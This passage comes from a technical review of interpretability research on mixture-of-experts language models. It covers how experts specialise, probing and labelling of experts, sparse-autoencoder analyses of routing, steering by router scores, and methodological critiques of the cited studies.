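The paper also shows that superposition could disappear entirely if the model had a separate expert for every possible set of active features. With $n$ features and $m$ dimensions, this would take $\binom{n}{m}$ experts, or about 17 trillion for 100 features and 10 dimensions. Real layers have a few hundred experts at most, so by this argument superposition should be reduced in practice but not eliminated.

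In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 models with ten experts each, using one expert per input, and looked for features that an expert represented cleanly, meaning without superposition. With ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no such feature and 387 had exactly one. Experts with one clean feature handled 9.6% of all inputs, 17.9% of inputs containing that feature and 67.2% of inputs in which it was the only feature. So the router tended to send a feature to the expert that represented it cleanly. But nearly half of the experts represented no feature cleanly, even though these models were far simpler than language models.

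### Probing neurons in real models

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in real language models, using the k-sparse probes described earlier. They compared six MoE models with six dense ones. Their 58 concepts included 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (the markup language for mathematical papers), 20 elements of code and 10 surface properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept they gathered 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. They trained each probe on three-quarters of the available tokens and tested it on the rest.

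They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that really show the concept) with recall (the share of concept tokens that the probe flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The MoE models scored higher than the dense models in all four categories of concept. The gap was widest at $k=1$, where a single neuron in an expert often gave a nearly perfect score, while dense models needed more neurons to reach similar scores. Scores also varied less from concept to concept in the MoE models.

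Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B to check whether the MoE models did better only because they had more weights. The two models have about the same total number of parameters, but OLMoE did clearly better while using only about a seventh of its parameters on each token. Across the MoE models, scores rose as the share of active experts fell. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth. The researchers conclude that sparse routing itself makes neurons less polysemantic.

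However, the procedure gives MoE models two advantages that have little to do with their neurons. For every concept and every $k$, the researchers trained a probe on each component (a feed-forward layer in a dense model or a single expert in an MoE model) and kept the best result in the model. MoE models have far more components to choose from. The table gives the numbers for five of the models, calculated from their configurations. The last column assumes the router uses all experts equally.

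| Model | Share of experts active | Components probed per concept | Average tokens per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dense | 32 | 5,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | 36 | 5,000 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 1,250 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | About 313 |

The best of 1,024 scores will tend to be higher than the best of 32, even if the typical score is the same. An average OLMoE expert also has only about 156 test tokens, compared with 1,250 for a layer of OLMo-7B, so its score is noisier and more likely to be high by luck. The paper describes a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing the top scorer, which suggests that the researchers chose it using the same test scores they report.

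The other advantage comes from probing an expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. The 5,000 tokens are balanced to begin with, but an expert's share of them may not be, and the paper mentions no rebalancing. If a fraction $p$ of an expert's tokens show the concept, a probe that answers "yes" every time has perfect recall and precision $p$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A neuron that fires on every token gets an F1 score of 0.67 on a balanced sample and 0.95 when nine in ten tokens show the concept. An expert that receives mostly LaTeX could therefore score well on a LaTeX concept even if none of its neurons are useful. Counting only the tokens routed to an expert also hides misses. If the router sends most subscripts to other experts, a neuron that catches every subscript in its own expert still misses most of them.

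The OLMo comparison controls for total parameter count but solves neither of these problems. OLMoE still has 32 times as many components to choose from, and OLMo-7B still has to pick out each concept from the full mixture of tokens. The trend with sparser routing has the same weakness, because the sparser models in the table also have more components and smaller samples.

For a fairer test, researchers could sort the tokens with OLMoE's router, probe the dense model's neurons separately on each group, and keep the best score from an equal number of probes. They could also score each MoE neuron on all 5,000 tokens, counting it as inactive on tokens sent to other experts. The gap is large enough that luck is unlikely to explain all of it, and it is reasonable to use the router's choice as a clue when interpreting an MoE model. But the published comparison measures the router and the neurons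 together, so it doesn't establish that routing made the neurons themselves cleaner.

### Labels for whole experts

If an expert's neurons are fairly clean and its tokens are related, one description might cover the entire expert. Herbst and colleagues tested this on every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, just under 1,100 experts in all. They ranked passages by the largest output that the expert produced on any token in them:

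$$\text{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|_2$$

Unlike a count of selections, this score is low for an expert that runs but adds almost nothing. For each expert, a language model (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) read 20 top-ranked passages and the words that the expert's output promoted most, then wrote a one-sentence label. The same model then received the label and 20 new passages, and had to identify the passages in which the expert was highly active. The expert was highly active in half of them, and some other expert in the layer was highly active in the other half.

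Most labels reached an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9, compared with 0.67 for answering "yes" every time. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another promotes role-playing game vocabulary, and a Qwen3 expert handles Iran's administrative geography. Herbst and colleagues argue that both sides of the older dispute were partly wrong, and that most experts perform narrow tasks that may or may not belong to a single subject.

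The LaTeX expert shows why counting inputs could miss such a role. The researchers grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into up to 5,000 clusters of related tokens. They then compared an expert's distribution over the clusters, $P$, with the average for its layer, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

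Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The score is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no clusters. With 5,000 clusters, the LaTeX expert scored 0.065 for the tokens it received, which were close to the ordinary distribution, and 0.349 for the tokens it promoted, which were much further from it.

Late-layer output scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which the researchers also take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Splitting clusters can never lower the divergence, so finer clusters should give higher scores anyway.

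The labels describe only a small part of what experts do. The researchers drew the passages from about 62,500 snippets of 32 tokens each and used each expert's top 40 to write and test its label. The average OLMoE expert processed about 250,000 tokens in that sample. An expert that combined several unrelated specialties, as rival accounts propose, could still get an excellent label for the one that produced its largest outputs.

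A high score doesn't guarantee that the label is right, either. One OLMoE expert was labelled "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures", with an F1 of 0.88. After a closer look, Herbst and colleagues concluded that it recognises recurring letter sequences inside names, whatever the names mean. One of its top passages was about the finance website GuruFocus. An expert with a describable role can also get a low score. One was active before verbs in general, but its label covered only verbs of achievement, so the scoring model rejected nine in ten of the correct passages and the F1 was 0.18.

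### The attribution test

Labels describe when an expert is active, so the researchers also tested whether the labels predict how experts affect the output. They chose ten experts at random from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE and had Gemini write 20 test sentences for each expert from its label alone. Each sentence had a trigger word, at which the expert should be active, and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target's logit.

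In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or within the top eight. Ranking first is much more informative than ranking in the top eight. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and raises the target's logit even slightly is in the top eight.

As a control, the researchers tested the same experts on sentences written for other experts, and in 80% of cases the router didn't select them. An average OLMoE expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens, so this rate alone doesn't show strong selectivity. But the router consistently selected the experts on their matching sentences. This shows that the labels predict routing on new text, which supports the view that individual experts have readable roles.

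Herbst and colleagues describe the result as causal, but they didn't disable or patch any experts. In Chinchilla, the dense model discussed in the previous section, direct contributions only loosely matched the effects of patching, and the same may be true here.

### Removing single experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, removed experts. In their best-known example, they used the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" and set the weights of one expert in layer 6 to zero, which cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. This is a large effect for one component out of 8,192, but it comes from a single prompt, and the researchers picked the expert because it already had the highest gate weight on that prompt.

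Their models differ from standard ones in how they route. The router doesn't score experts directly from the residual stream $h$, but first projects it into a space of 64 dimensions and scales the result to length 1. It then compares the direction of the result with a learned centroid $c_j$ for each expert:

$$p = \frac{Ph}{\|Ph\|}, \qquad s_j = \tau\, \frac{p \cdot c_j}{\|c_j\|}$$

where $P$ is the projection and $\tau$ is a constant. Only the angle between the two vectors matters. Tokens and experts thus occupy the same space, and a researcher can compare experts by their positions without running any text through the model.

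The difference in the experts themselves is larger. Each one reads a single direction from the residual stream and writes a single direction back:

$$E_j(h) = w_{\text{up},j}\; \text{Swish}(w_{\text{down},j} \cdot h)$$

An expert of this kind is one neuron, whereas an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768. The knockout therefore shows that removing one well-chosen neuron can have a large effect, but not whether the hundreds of neurons in an ordinary expert share a purpose. The models are also small, with 76 to 84 million parameters, and were trained only on Wikipedia articles.

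Even here, most experts lacked a clear role. Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the ten words that each expert promoted most and judged about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists in one category and another 65% to be moderately polysemantic. They call the experts "monosemantic by construction", but even if an expert writes in only one direction, that direction can have several meanings.

Tests on four kinds of words gave mixed results. Blocking one expert reduced the probability of time-related words by 33.7% and of geographical words by 23.2%. For number words and for connectives such as "moreover", blocking the chosen expert had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert also changed nothing, but this is a weak control because, with about a dozen of 1,024 experts active in a layer, a random one would almost never have been running.

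In a more convincing test, the researchers left the expert in place and changed the direction it writes to. This reduced the probability of geographical words by 45.8% on relevant prompts and had no effect on unrelated ones. Steering worked about as well in a version with an ordinary linear router, so the control doesn't depend on the unusual routing. With a linear router, however, the researchers can't find the right expert from its position alone.

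### A model designed to be readable

MoE-X, the model in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, is designed to be readable from the start. An MoE layer with $M$ experts of $D$ neurons each is equivalent to one very wide layer with $MD$ neurons, most of them switched off at any time. The paper's preliminary experiments suggested that wide layers with few active neurons are easier to interpret, but in an ordinary MoE model nearly all the neurons inside a selected expert are active.

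They made two changes. They replaced the smooth activation function with ReLU, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. They also redesigned the router to prefer experts that will have few active neurons on the token at hand. Computing every expert's activations would defeat the purpose of an MoE model, so the router estimates the number instead. It treats an expert's weights as draws from a normal distribution, which gives

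$$\text{active neurons in expert } j \;\approx\; D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation of the expert's neuron inputs, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The designers first tested the model on chess, where the board position provides a known set of concepts. Coverage is the F1 score of the best neuron for each board property, averaged over the properties. Reconstruction measures how well the position can be recovered from the neurons together. All the models below use the same number of parameters per move token.

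| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| PEER (many very small experts) | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet-HD (many very small experts) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch (standard MoE, 2 of 8 experts) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X (2 of 8 experts) | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

An ordinary MoE model already achieves nearly all of the gain in coverage. The redesign mainly improves reconstruction, and most of that improvement comes from ReLU, since ReLU with a standard router reaches 0.829 on reconstruction. Like the probing study, coverage uses the best neuron for each concept, which favours models with more neurons. The eight experts have 16,384 neurons in total, compared with 4,096 in the dense model.

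PEER and Monet-HD, which use many small experts, scored below the dense model on both measures, so more and smaller experts do not always help. The MoE-X paper attributes the low scores to a shortcut these models use to search through their experts, which ties the experts' gate weights together. If that is correct, how a router chooses experts may matter as much as how few it runs.

On ordinary text, the loss in performance is small but uneven. The designers compared MoE-X with Switch models of the same size on four datasets at two sizes, measuring perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. MoE-X was worse in five of the eight comparisons and better in three. Its largest deficit was on WikiText2, where the small version's perplexity was 42.58 against 38.90 for Switch. MoE-X beat GPT-2 in every comparison, but it used more active parameters, with 180 million against 124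 million at the small size and 555 million against 354 million at the medium size.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also provide readable units, but substituting its reconstructions for a model's activations makes the model perform worse. When MoE-X's designers did this with GPT-2 Small, perplexity on OpenWebText rose from 22.83 to 31.60. MoE-X avoids this problem because its readable units are the model's own neurons. In a test of whether a language model could predict from a unit's label which passages would activate the unit, the small MoE-X roughly matched the SAE, and the medium version did better than the SAE.

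## Evidence that one expert combines unrelated features

A layer of gpt-oss-20b has only 32 experts, but ordinary text contains thousands of distinguishable kinds of material, so each expert has to handle many of them. Lasy and colleagues call these kinds micro-domains. Anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, for example, would be micro-domains within medicine. Researchers disagree about whether the micro-domains that share an expert have anything in common. Lasy and colleagues argue that they have little to do with one another, which they call the superposed specialisation hypothesis. The alternative, which they call the domain specialisation hypothesis, is that the router sends related micro-domains to the same expert, so that each expert covers a recognisable domain.

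One of their arguments concerns interference. Features that share neurons interfere with one another only when they are active at the same time. Anatomy often comes up with diseases but rarely with C++, so an expert could use the same neurons for anatomy and C++ with little interference. The toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues fit this reasoning, because features in those models interfered only with others in the same expert. Training would then tend to put features that occur together into different experts. But related tokens often need similar processing, and if several experts each handle some of those tokens, each has to learn the processing separately. This favors keeping related features together, and interference alone doesn't determine which pressure is stronger.

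Load balancing could have a similar effect. A document mostly covers one subject. If developers compute the balancing penalty over a few documents at a time, training pushes the router to spread a medical document's tokens over all the experts, so no single expert can specialize in medicine. The effect should weaken as the batch grows. OLMoE's developers used batches of four million tokens, which would contain many subjects, but some developers compute the penalty over smaller portions of a batch. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) cites earlier work in which balancing over small portions led models to use the same experts for every topic.

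### Which features select an expert

Lasy and colleagues tested their hypothesis with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, looking for the latents that lead the router to select each expert. Let $s_i(x)$ be the router's score for expert $i$, and let $\tau_i(x)$ be the score that the expert has to beat to be among the top $k$. They define

$$m_i(x) = s_i(x) - \tau_i(x), \qquad c_{if}(x) = z_f\; d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i(x),$$

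where $m_i$ is the margin by which the expert gets in or misses out, $z_f$ is the activation of latent $f$ and $d_f$ is the latent's direction. The number $c_{if}$ estimates how much the margin would fall without that latent. For each expert, the researchers kept the 20 latents whose positive contributions were most specific to the tokens that the expert received.

A language model then wrote a label for each latent, and the researchers sorted the labels into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered a single narrow topic, its 20 latents would all fall into one cluster. If its latents were a random draw, they would occupy on average

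$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters. The actual averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert's latents are more closely related than a random draw but still cover many separate subjects.

These counts depend partly on a rule that assigns each latent to at most one expert. If two experts both handle Java, each keeps only the Java latents for which it has the higher score, and its remaining places go to latents further down its list, which may concern something else and so raise the count. The rule could also lower the count by removing general-purpose latents from most of the experts that respond to them. The distortion is probably modest in gpt-oss-20b, whose dictionary has 131,072 latents for 32 experts, so there is usually another Java latent to replace one that an expert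 loses. It could be larger in OLMoE, which has 32,768 latents for 64 experts.

The choice of clustering matters more. A random draw would occupy 8.8 of 10 clusters and 19.1 of 200, so the raw count is hard to interpret without a baseline. The baseline of 16.6 for 50 clusters also assumes that they are equal in size. If five of them held half of the latents, a random draw would occupy only about 13.4 clusters, and the experts would look nearly as mixed as chance. Shuffling the real latents among experts would give a fairer comparison.

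Requiring all of an expert's latents to fall in a single cluster is too strict a test of the domain hypothesis. An expert devoted to medicine could have latents in separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and procedures, and Lasy and colleagues define a domain as a group of such micro-domains. Latents labelled "closing brackets in LaTeX" and "closing tags in HTML" could also land in different clusters, even though both might call for the same operation. The result is therefore good evidence against experts with one narrow topic, but weaker evidence that the topics within an expert are unrelated.

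### Explaining an expert through many latents

If an expert has several unrelated roles, a description based on its strongest activations will tend to cover only one of them. Lasy and colleagues developed RouterInterp to avoid this. For each of 45 latents per expert, it gives a language model passages where the latent is active and the token goes to the expert, along with passages where the latent is active but the token goes elsewhere. The contrast helps the language model work out what else the router requires. The language model then writes one description that covers all the latents.

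To score a description, another language model reads 100 new passages and predicts which of them contain tokens the router sent to the expert. Fifteen of the passages do, which roughly matches how often the router selects an average expert. The table gives the F1 scores, averaged over experts and layers.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |
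| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Description from the expert's largest outputs | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

Herbst and colleagues used the third method to label whole experts. On OLMoE it did worse than a plain list of tokens, and 19% of its descriptions scored zero because they were too narrow. RouterInterp did better, but its descriptions are still far from complete. In one of its two gpt-oss versions, only 47% of the passages that the scoring model flagged contained tokens for the expert being described, and the model flagged 64% of all the passages that contained such tokens.

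The improvement alone doesn't prove that experts combine unrelated features, since 45 sets of contrasting examples might also help with a coherent expert. The descriptions provide more direct evidence. One expert is active on C and C++ preprocessor directives and also on spices and herbs, and another is active on both medical conditions and electronic components.

It may seem odd that a router, which scores each expert with one vector $r_i$, could select tokens with so little in common. But if the SAE approximates the router's input as a sum of latent directions, then

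$$s_i(x) = r_i \cdot x \;\approx\; \sum_f z_f\,(r_i \cdot d_f),$$

and any latent whose direction overlaps with $r_i$ raises the score. One vector can overlap with the directions for both preprocessor directives and spices, even if those directions are nearly perpendicular to each other.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral developers' topic count on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of The Pile. A few experts strongly favoured GitHub or arXiv, but for most experts, each source's share of the tokens they received was no higher than its share of the corpus. This makes experts that specialise in broad sources unlikely, but it doesn't rule out narrow specialists, because an expert for closing brackets could also receive tokens from every source.

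Evidence of language-specific experts may seem to contradict the view that one expert combines unrelated features. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how four MoE models route translations of the same sentences. The models mostly used different experts for different languages in the early and late layers, but shared experts across languages in the middle layers. Steering the router towards middle-layer experts that were often active on the same task in English improved performance by 1–2% on average. In one case, accuracy on Bengali mathematics problems rose from 0.776 to 0.824.

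Lasy and colleagues accept such results but argue that an expert the router often selects for Spanish may also do many other things, and that Spanish may be a small part of its work on a broader mix of text. The objection is fair, because Bandarkar and colleagues identified specialised experts by how much more often the router selected them on one kind of text than on general text. This difference shows that an expert takes part in processing a language or task, but does not show what else the expert does.

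### Splitting a latent's activation among experts

The router may select an expert that then adds almost nothing to the result. Zhuo and colleagues, at ByteDance, therefore measured what each expert contributes to the features in the layer's output. They trained an SAE on the output of an MoE layer, which is the weighted sum $y = \sum_j g_j u_j$, with $u_j$ the output of expert $j$. An active latent $i$ has the activation

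$$f_i = w_i \cdot y + b_i = \sum_j g_j\,(w_i \cdot u_j) + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that the latent responds to and $b_i$ is a constant. Each term in the sum belongs to one expert. The split is exact because the SAE computes its latents linearly up to the final threshold, and the threshold leaves active latents unchanged. It is exact only for the latents, however. The SAE still reconstructs the layer's output with some error.

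As an invented example, suppose three experts contribute 3, 1 and −0.5 to a latent and the constant is −0.5, so the activation is 3. Zhuo and colleagues keep only the positive contributions, which gives the first expert a 75% share and the second 25%. They average these shares over a corpus of 1.5 billion tokens and rescale them so that each latent's shares add up to 100%. They count an expert as dominating a latent if its share is at least 20%.

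They applied this to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. At layer 30, the largest contributor to an active latent supplied 0.512 of the total on average, while the largest gate weight averaged 0.231. The smallest contribution averaged 0.005 and the smallest gate weight 0.074. Contributions are therefore much more concentrated than the gate weights.

Part of this concentration comes from sorting the shares, since the largest share would average 0.34 even if the total were split uniformly at random among eight experts. The averages for each latent are stronger evidence, because an expert has to contribute repeatedly to have a high average. At layer 30, 62.1% of latents had exactly one dominant expert, 23.0% had two and 13.6% had none. But the threshold for dominance was 0.2, so even a sole dominant expert may supply only a fifth of a latent's activation, with the rest coming in small amounts from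 many others.

Across the three layers, an expert was the only dominant one for 46% to 59% of the latents in its set. These percentages largely follow from the sizes of the sets and the number of latents with a single dominant expert. At layer 30, an average expert dominates 9,170 latents, so the sets of all 128 experts contain about 1.17 million latents, counting each latent once for every expert that dominates it. The 651,000 latents with a single dominant expert make up 55% of that total.

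To find out what the sets contain, the researchers had a language model label up to 2,000 latents per expert. For expert 50, 86.7% of the labels concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% for a random sample from the other experts. The share of labels on the expert's main topic was 78.6% for an expert on front-end web code, 78.1% for one on geometry and 59.1% for one on arithmetic and polynomials. These sets are much more coherent than one would expect under the superposed hypothesis. However, these are only four of the 128 experts, and the percentages count every latent equally, whether it is active on a thousand tokens or a million. An expert with thousands of rare Java latents could therefore still be active mostly on other topics.

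Expert 72 is a clear counterexample. Some of its latents concern exercise and health, others concern algorithms and data structures, and the language model labelled it "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness". Zhuo and colleagues say that most experts concentrate on "a few themes", which is compatible with either hypothesis. They then had the language model sort all the experts into domains, which produced 11 groups, including 28 experts for computing and 20 for mathematics and reasoning. Each expert could belong to only one group, so we can't tell from this step how many combine unrelated subjects as expert 72 does.

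### Paths through several layers

Even if single experts combine unrelated features, the sequence of experts that a token visits may separate those features better. Ye and colleagues make this claim based on about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text, which they grouped by the top-ranked expert at each of nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for the same idea. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids. These are only examples, and with trillions of possible sequences, it is unclear how much of the text falls into groups large enough to interpret.

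Ye and colleagues explain the pattern by how quickly routing information changes. The part of the residual stream that the router can read predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. The unreadable part predicted the next layer's top expert 65–75% of the time. They propose that each layer turns some of the information in the unreadable part into a signal for the next router. A simpler explanation is that the unreadable part covers nearly all of the residual stream, so it would predict most things better. Their main comparison is also between these two parts, whereas a direct test of the claim would score single experts and whole paths in the same way.

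*What MoE Routing Controls* describes a causal test of paths in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For example, the researchers built a path for religion by running words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through the model and taking the most common top-ranked expert at each layer. While the model generated text, they added a fixed amount to the router's score for that expert, usually in layers 16 to 31. The router chose the other seven experts as usual. As a control, they added the same amount to the score of a random expert at each layer.

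The largest effect was on format. After a colon in a Python type annotation, the model normally writes a type such as "float". When the researchers steered the colon onto the path for colons in clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 on random paths. The outputs were mostly digit strings like "188108824081", which are not times, so the path seems to carry something closer to "write digits" than "write a time".

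Concept paths had a weaker effect. A religion path built from Chinese words made English religion words 7.1 times as likely as on a random path, but their probability only rose from 0.0012 to 0.0083. The Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the effect can't simply come from repeating the words used to define the path. A money path made money words 3.6 times as likely as on a random path, but the model didn't write them any more often.

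The researchers suspect that digits persist because each digit makes another more likely. Steering only the first four tokens still gave a digit share of 0.60, compared with 0.79 for steering every token, which supports this explanation. Concept words may not reinforce themselves in this way.

The experiment shows that choosing different experts can change the output, but it gives limited support to the idea that each path has one meaning. Steering had a strong effect for only two of the nine concepts, religion and money. It had a weak effect for law and no reliable effect for the other six. Promoting the path for nature raised the probability of religion words and lowered that of nature words. Results also varied across models. The effect of steering toward religion was 3.2 times the random level in Qwen1.5-MoE but 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

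The steering also gave the promoted expert an unnaturally high gate weight of about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for an expert that ranks first without steering. When the researchers set the religion expert's weight to 0.42, religion words were still 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, although the effect was not statistically significant on a second list of words. At a weight of 0.125, an equal share for each of eight experts, the effect disappeared. Zhuo and colleagues found an average top weight of 0.231 at layer 30 of the same model, so the effect may often be small when the model runs normally.

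The researchers also removed single experts that the model itself had selected. This did not reliably reduce the relevant predictions more than removing a comparable expert did. Other experts may compensate for the missing one, and the researchers have not yet tested removing a whole path.

### Whether routing only reflects geometry

Wang and colleagues doubt that specialisation is a property of experts at all. The router multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $P$, so the scores of two tokens can differ only as much as their hidden states allow:

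$$\|Ph_1 - Ph_2\| \;\le\; \|P\|\;\|h_1 - h_2\|$$

They prove a tighter version of this bound, based on the directions in which hidden states vary most, and confirm the pattern in five models. Tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores and so mostly go to the same experts. On this account, an expert receives mathematical text because the model already gives mathematical tokens similar hidden states. If so, understanding the experts requires understanding the hidden states, which is just as hard in a dense model.

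In their abstract, they go further and say that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use. But in their own measurements, tokens with very different hidden states sometimes got similar scores, which contradicts the claim that similar hidden states are necessary. The superposed hypothesis predicts this, since unrelated features can raise the same expert's score.

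The geometric account helps explain some conflicting results about individual tokens. The OpenMoE team found that particular tokens went to the same few experts whatever the context. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang and colleagues compared "apple" in everyday text and in code, and found that the experts overlapped heavily in the first layer but less in later ones, where hidden states include more of the context. In the small models of Ternovtsii and Bilak, 86% of the experts for "bank" differed between river and finance contexts. The remaining overlap is well above chance, because those models use only about a dozen of 1,024 experts per layer.

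Wang and colleagues also found that routing is often hard to interpret. In deeper layers, unrelated prompts could activate nearly identical sets of experts, although the sets diverged once the model began generating text. An expert's role in processing a prompt may therefore poorly predict its role in generating the answer.

However, the fact that hidden states determine routing doesn't mean that the experts are interchangeable. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show how training links a router to its experts. Take a token with hidden state $x$ that goes to expert $i$. The gradients for the router's vector $r_i$ and for the input weights $w_{i,k}$ of the expert's neuron $k$ are

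$$\nabla_{r_i}\mathcal{L} = \gamma_i\,x, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}}\mathcal{L} = \delta_{i,k}\,x,$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ are single numbers. Both sets of weights therefore move along the same direction. If the token goes elsewhere, neither changes, so long as training uses no balancing penalty. Over time, the router's vector and the expert's weights both become weighted sums of the hidden states that the expert has processed.

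$\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ can differ in size and sign, so the derivation doesn't guarantee alignment. Ahrac and colleagues therefore checked three trained models on 1,000 Wikipedia titles and found that higher router scores went with stronger responses inside the selected expert. They then removed the direction of $r_i$ from the expert's input in OLMoE while keeping the same experts and gate weights. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the model's loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a control direction typically did.

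The expert thus uses some of the information that led the router to select it. This complicates the distinction Ye and colleagues draw between a control signal for the router and content for the expert, because the control signal is also content. It also makes the router's choice a useful clue to the expert's computation, and some researchers use that choice to select the feature dictionary.

Ahrac and colleagues argue that the usual balancing penalty damages this link because it changes every router vector on every token. They trained two models with about a billion parameters that differed only in how they balanced the load. The average cosine similarity between router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty, depending on the layer, and 0.13 to 0.32 with adjustable biases. They conclude that the penalty reduces specialisation.

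Similar router vectors don't necessarily mean less selective routing, though. If each vector is a shared part $m$ plus an individual part $e_j$, the score for expert $j$ is

$$r_j \cdot x = m \cdot x + e_j \cdot x.$$

The first term is the same for every expert, so it doesn't change the experts' ranking or the gate weights in a standard softmax router. Wang and colleagues prove a closely related result for a simplified model, in which balancing makes the router unaffected by any direction that all hidden states share. Subtracting the vectors' average before comparing them would show whether their individual parts have also become more alike.

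Ahrac and colleagues also trained a model without a learned router. Each expert kept a running average of the hidden states it had received, and each token went to the experts whose averages were most similar to its own hidden state. Perplexity during training was 15.40, slightly worse than 15.01 for a comparable model with a learned router. Grouping tokens by their hidden states therefore accounts for much of what a router does in a model of this size. This supports Wang and colleagues' view of how selection works, but it doesn't show what the experts do with the tokens.

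### Which findings conflict

Studies of specialisation use the same vocabulary for at least four different measurements.

| Measurement | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which tokens the router sends to an expert | Lasy and colleagues find many topics per expert |
| Contribution | How much an expert adds to a feature in the output | Zhuo and colleagues find that one or two experts dominate most latents |
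| Neuron selectivity | Whether a single neuron predicts a concept | Herbst and colleagues find less polysemantic neurons in MoE models |
| Causal effect | What changes when researchers alter an expert or its selection | *What MoE Routing Controls* reports strong effects on format and weak ones on topic |

A mixed expert can contain clean neurons. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons, and some could respond only to spices while others responded only to preprocessor directives. Similarly, the same expert can dominate both a latent for Java and a latent for fitness, so a latent with a single dominant expert doesn't imply an expert with a single subject. The geometric account is also compatible with the steering results, because hidden states can determine which experts run even though running different experts would change the output.

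The removal experiments don't yet conflict either, because the experts that Ternovtsii and Bilak removed were single neurons in small models, unlike those in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Two studies disagree about whether one short description can cover an expert. Herbst and colleagues expect that it can, because they found clean neurons inside experts and assume that the router sends each expert a coherent family of inputs. Lasy and colleagues dispute that assumption. Both groups tested descriptions of OLMoE experts based on each expert's largest outputs. Herbst and colleagues report mostly F1 scores above 0.8, while Lasy and colleagues report an average of 0.305. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since Lasy and colleagues required a closer match and only 15% of their test passages were positive examples, compared with half in the other study. The rest probably reflects the choice of passages. Herbst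 and colleagues tested their descriptions on passages where the expert's output was unusually large, while Lasy and colleagues included any passage with a token that reached the expert. The broader test is more relevant to what an expert does in ordinary use, and it counts against the view that one short description can cover an expert.

It is less clear how unrelated an expert's roles usually are. The Java and geometry experts that Zhuo and colleagues found seem to conflict with latents scattered over 11 clusters, but the two results come from different models. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has about 92,000 expert neurons divided among 32 experts, while each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 98,000 divided among 128. Smaller experts may have fewer roles, as the readability view would predict. Running RouterInterp on Qwen3-30B-A3B, or splitting latent activations among the experts of gpt-oss-20b,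 would show whether the difference comes from the models or the methods.

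## Activation patching when an edit changes which experts run

In a dense model, an edit to one layer changes the inputs to later layers, but the same weights process them. In a mixture-of-experts model, the edit can also make a later router select a different expert, causing that layer's output to change abruptly. The routers after it receive this changed output and may then select different experts too.

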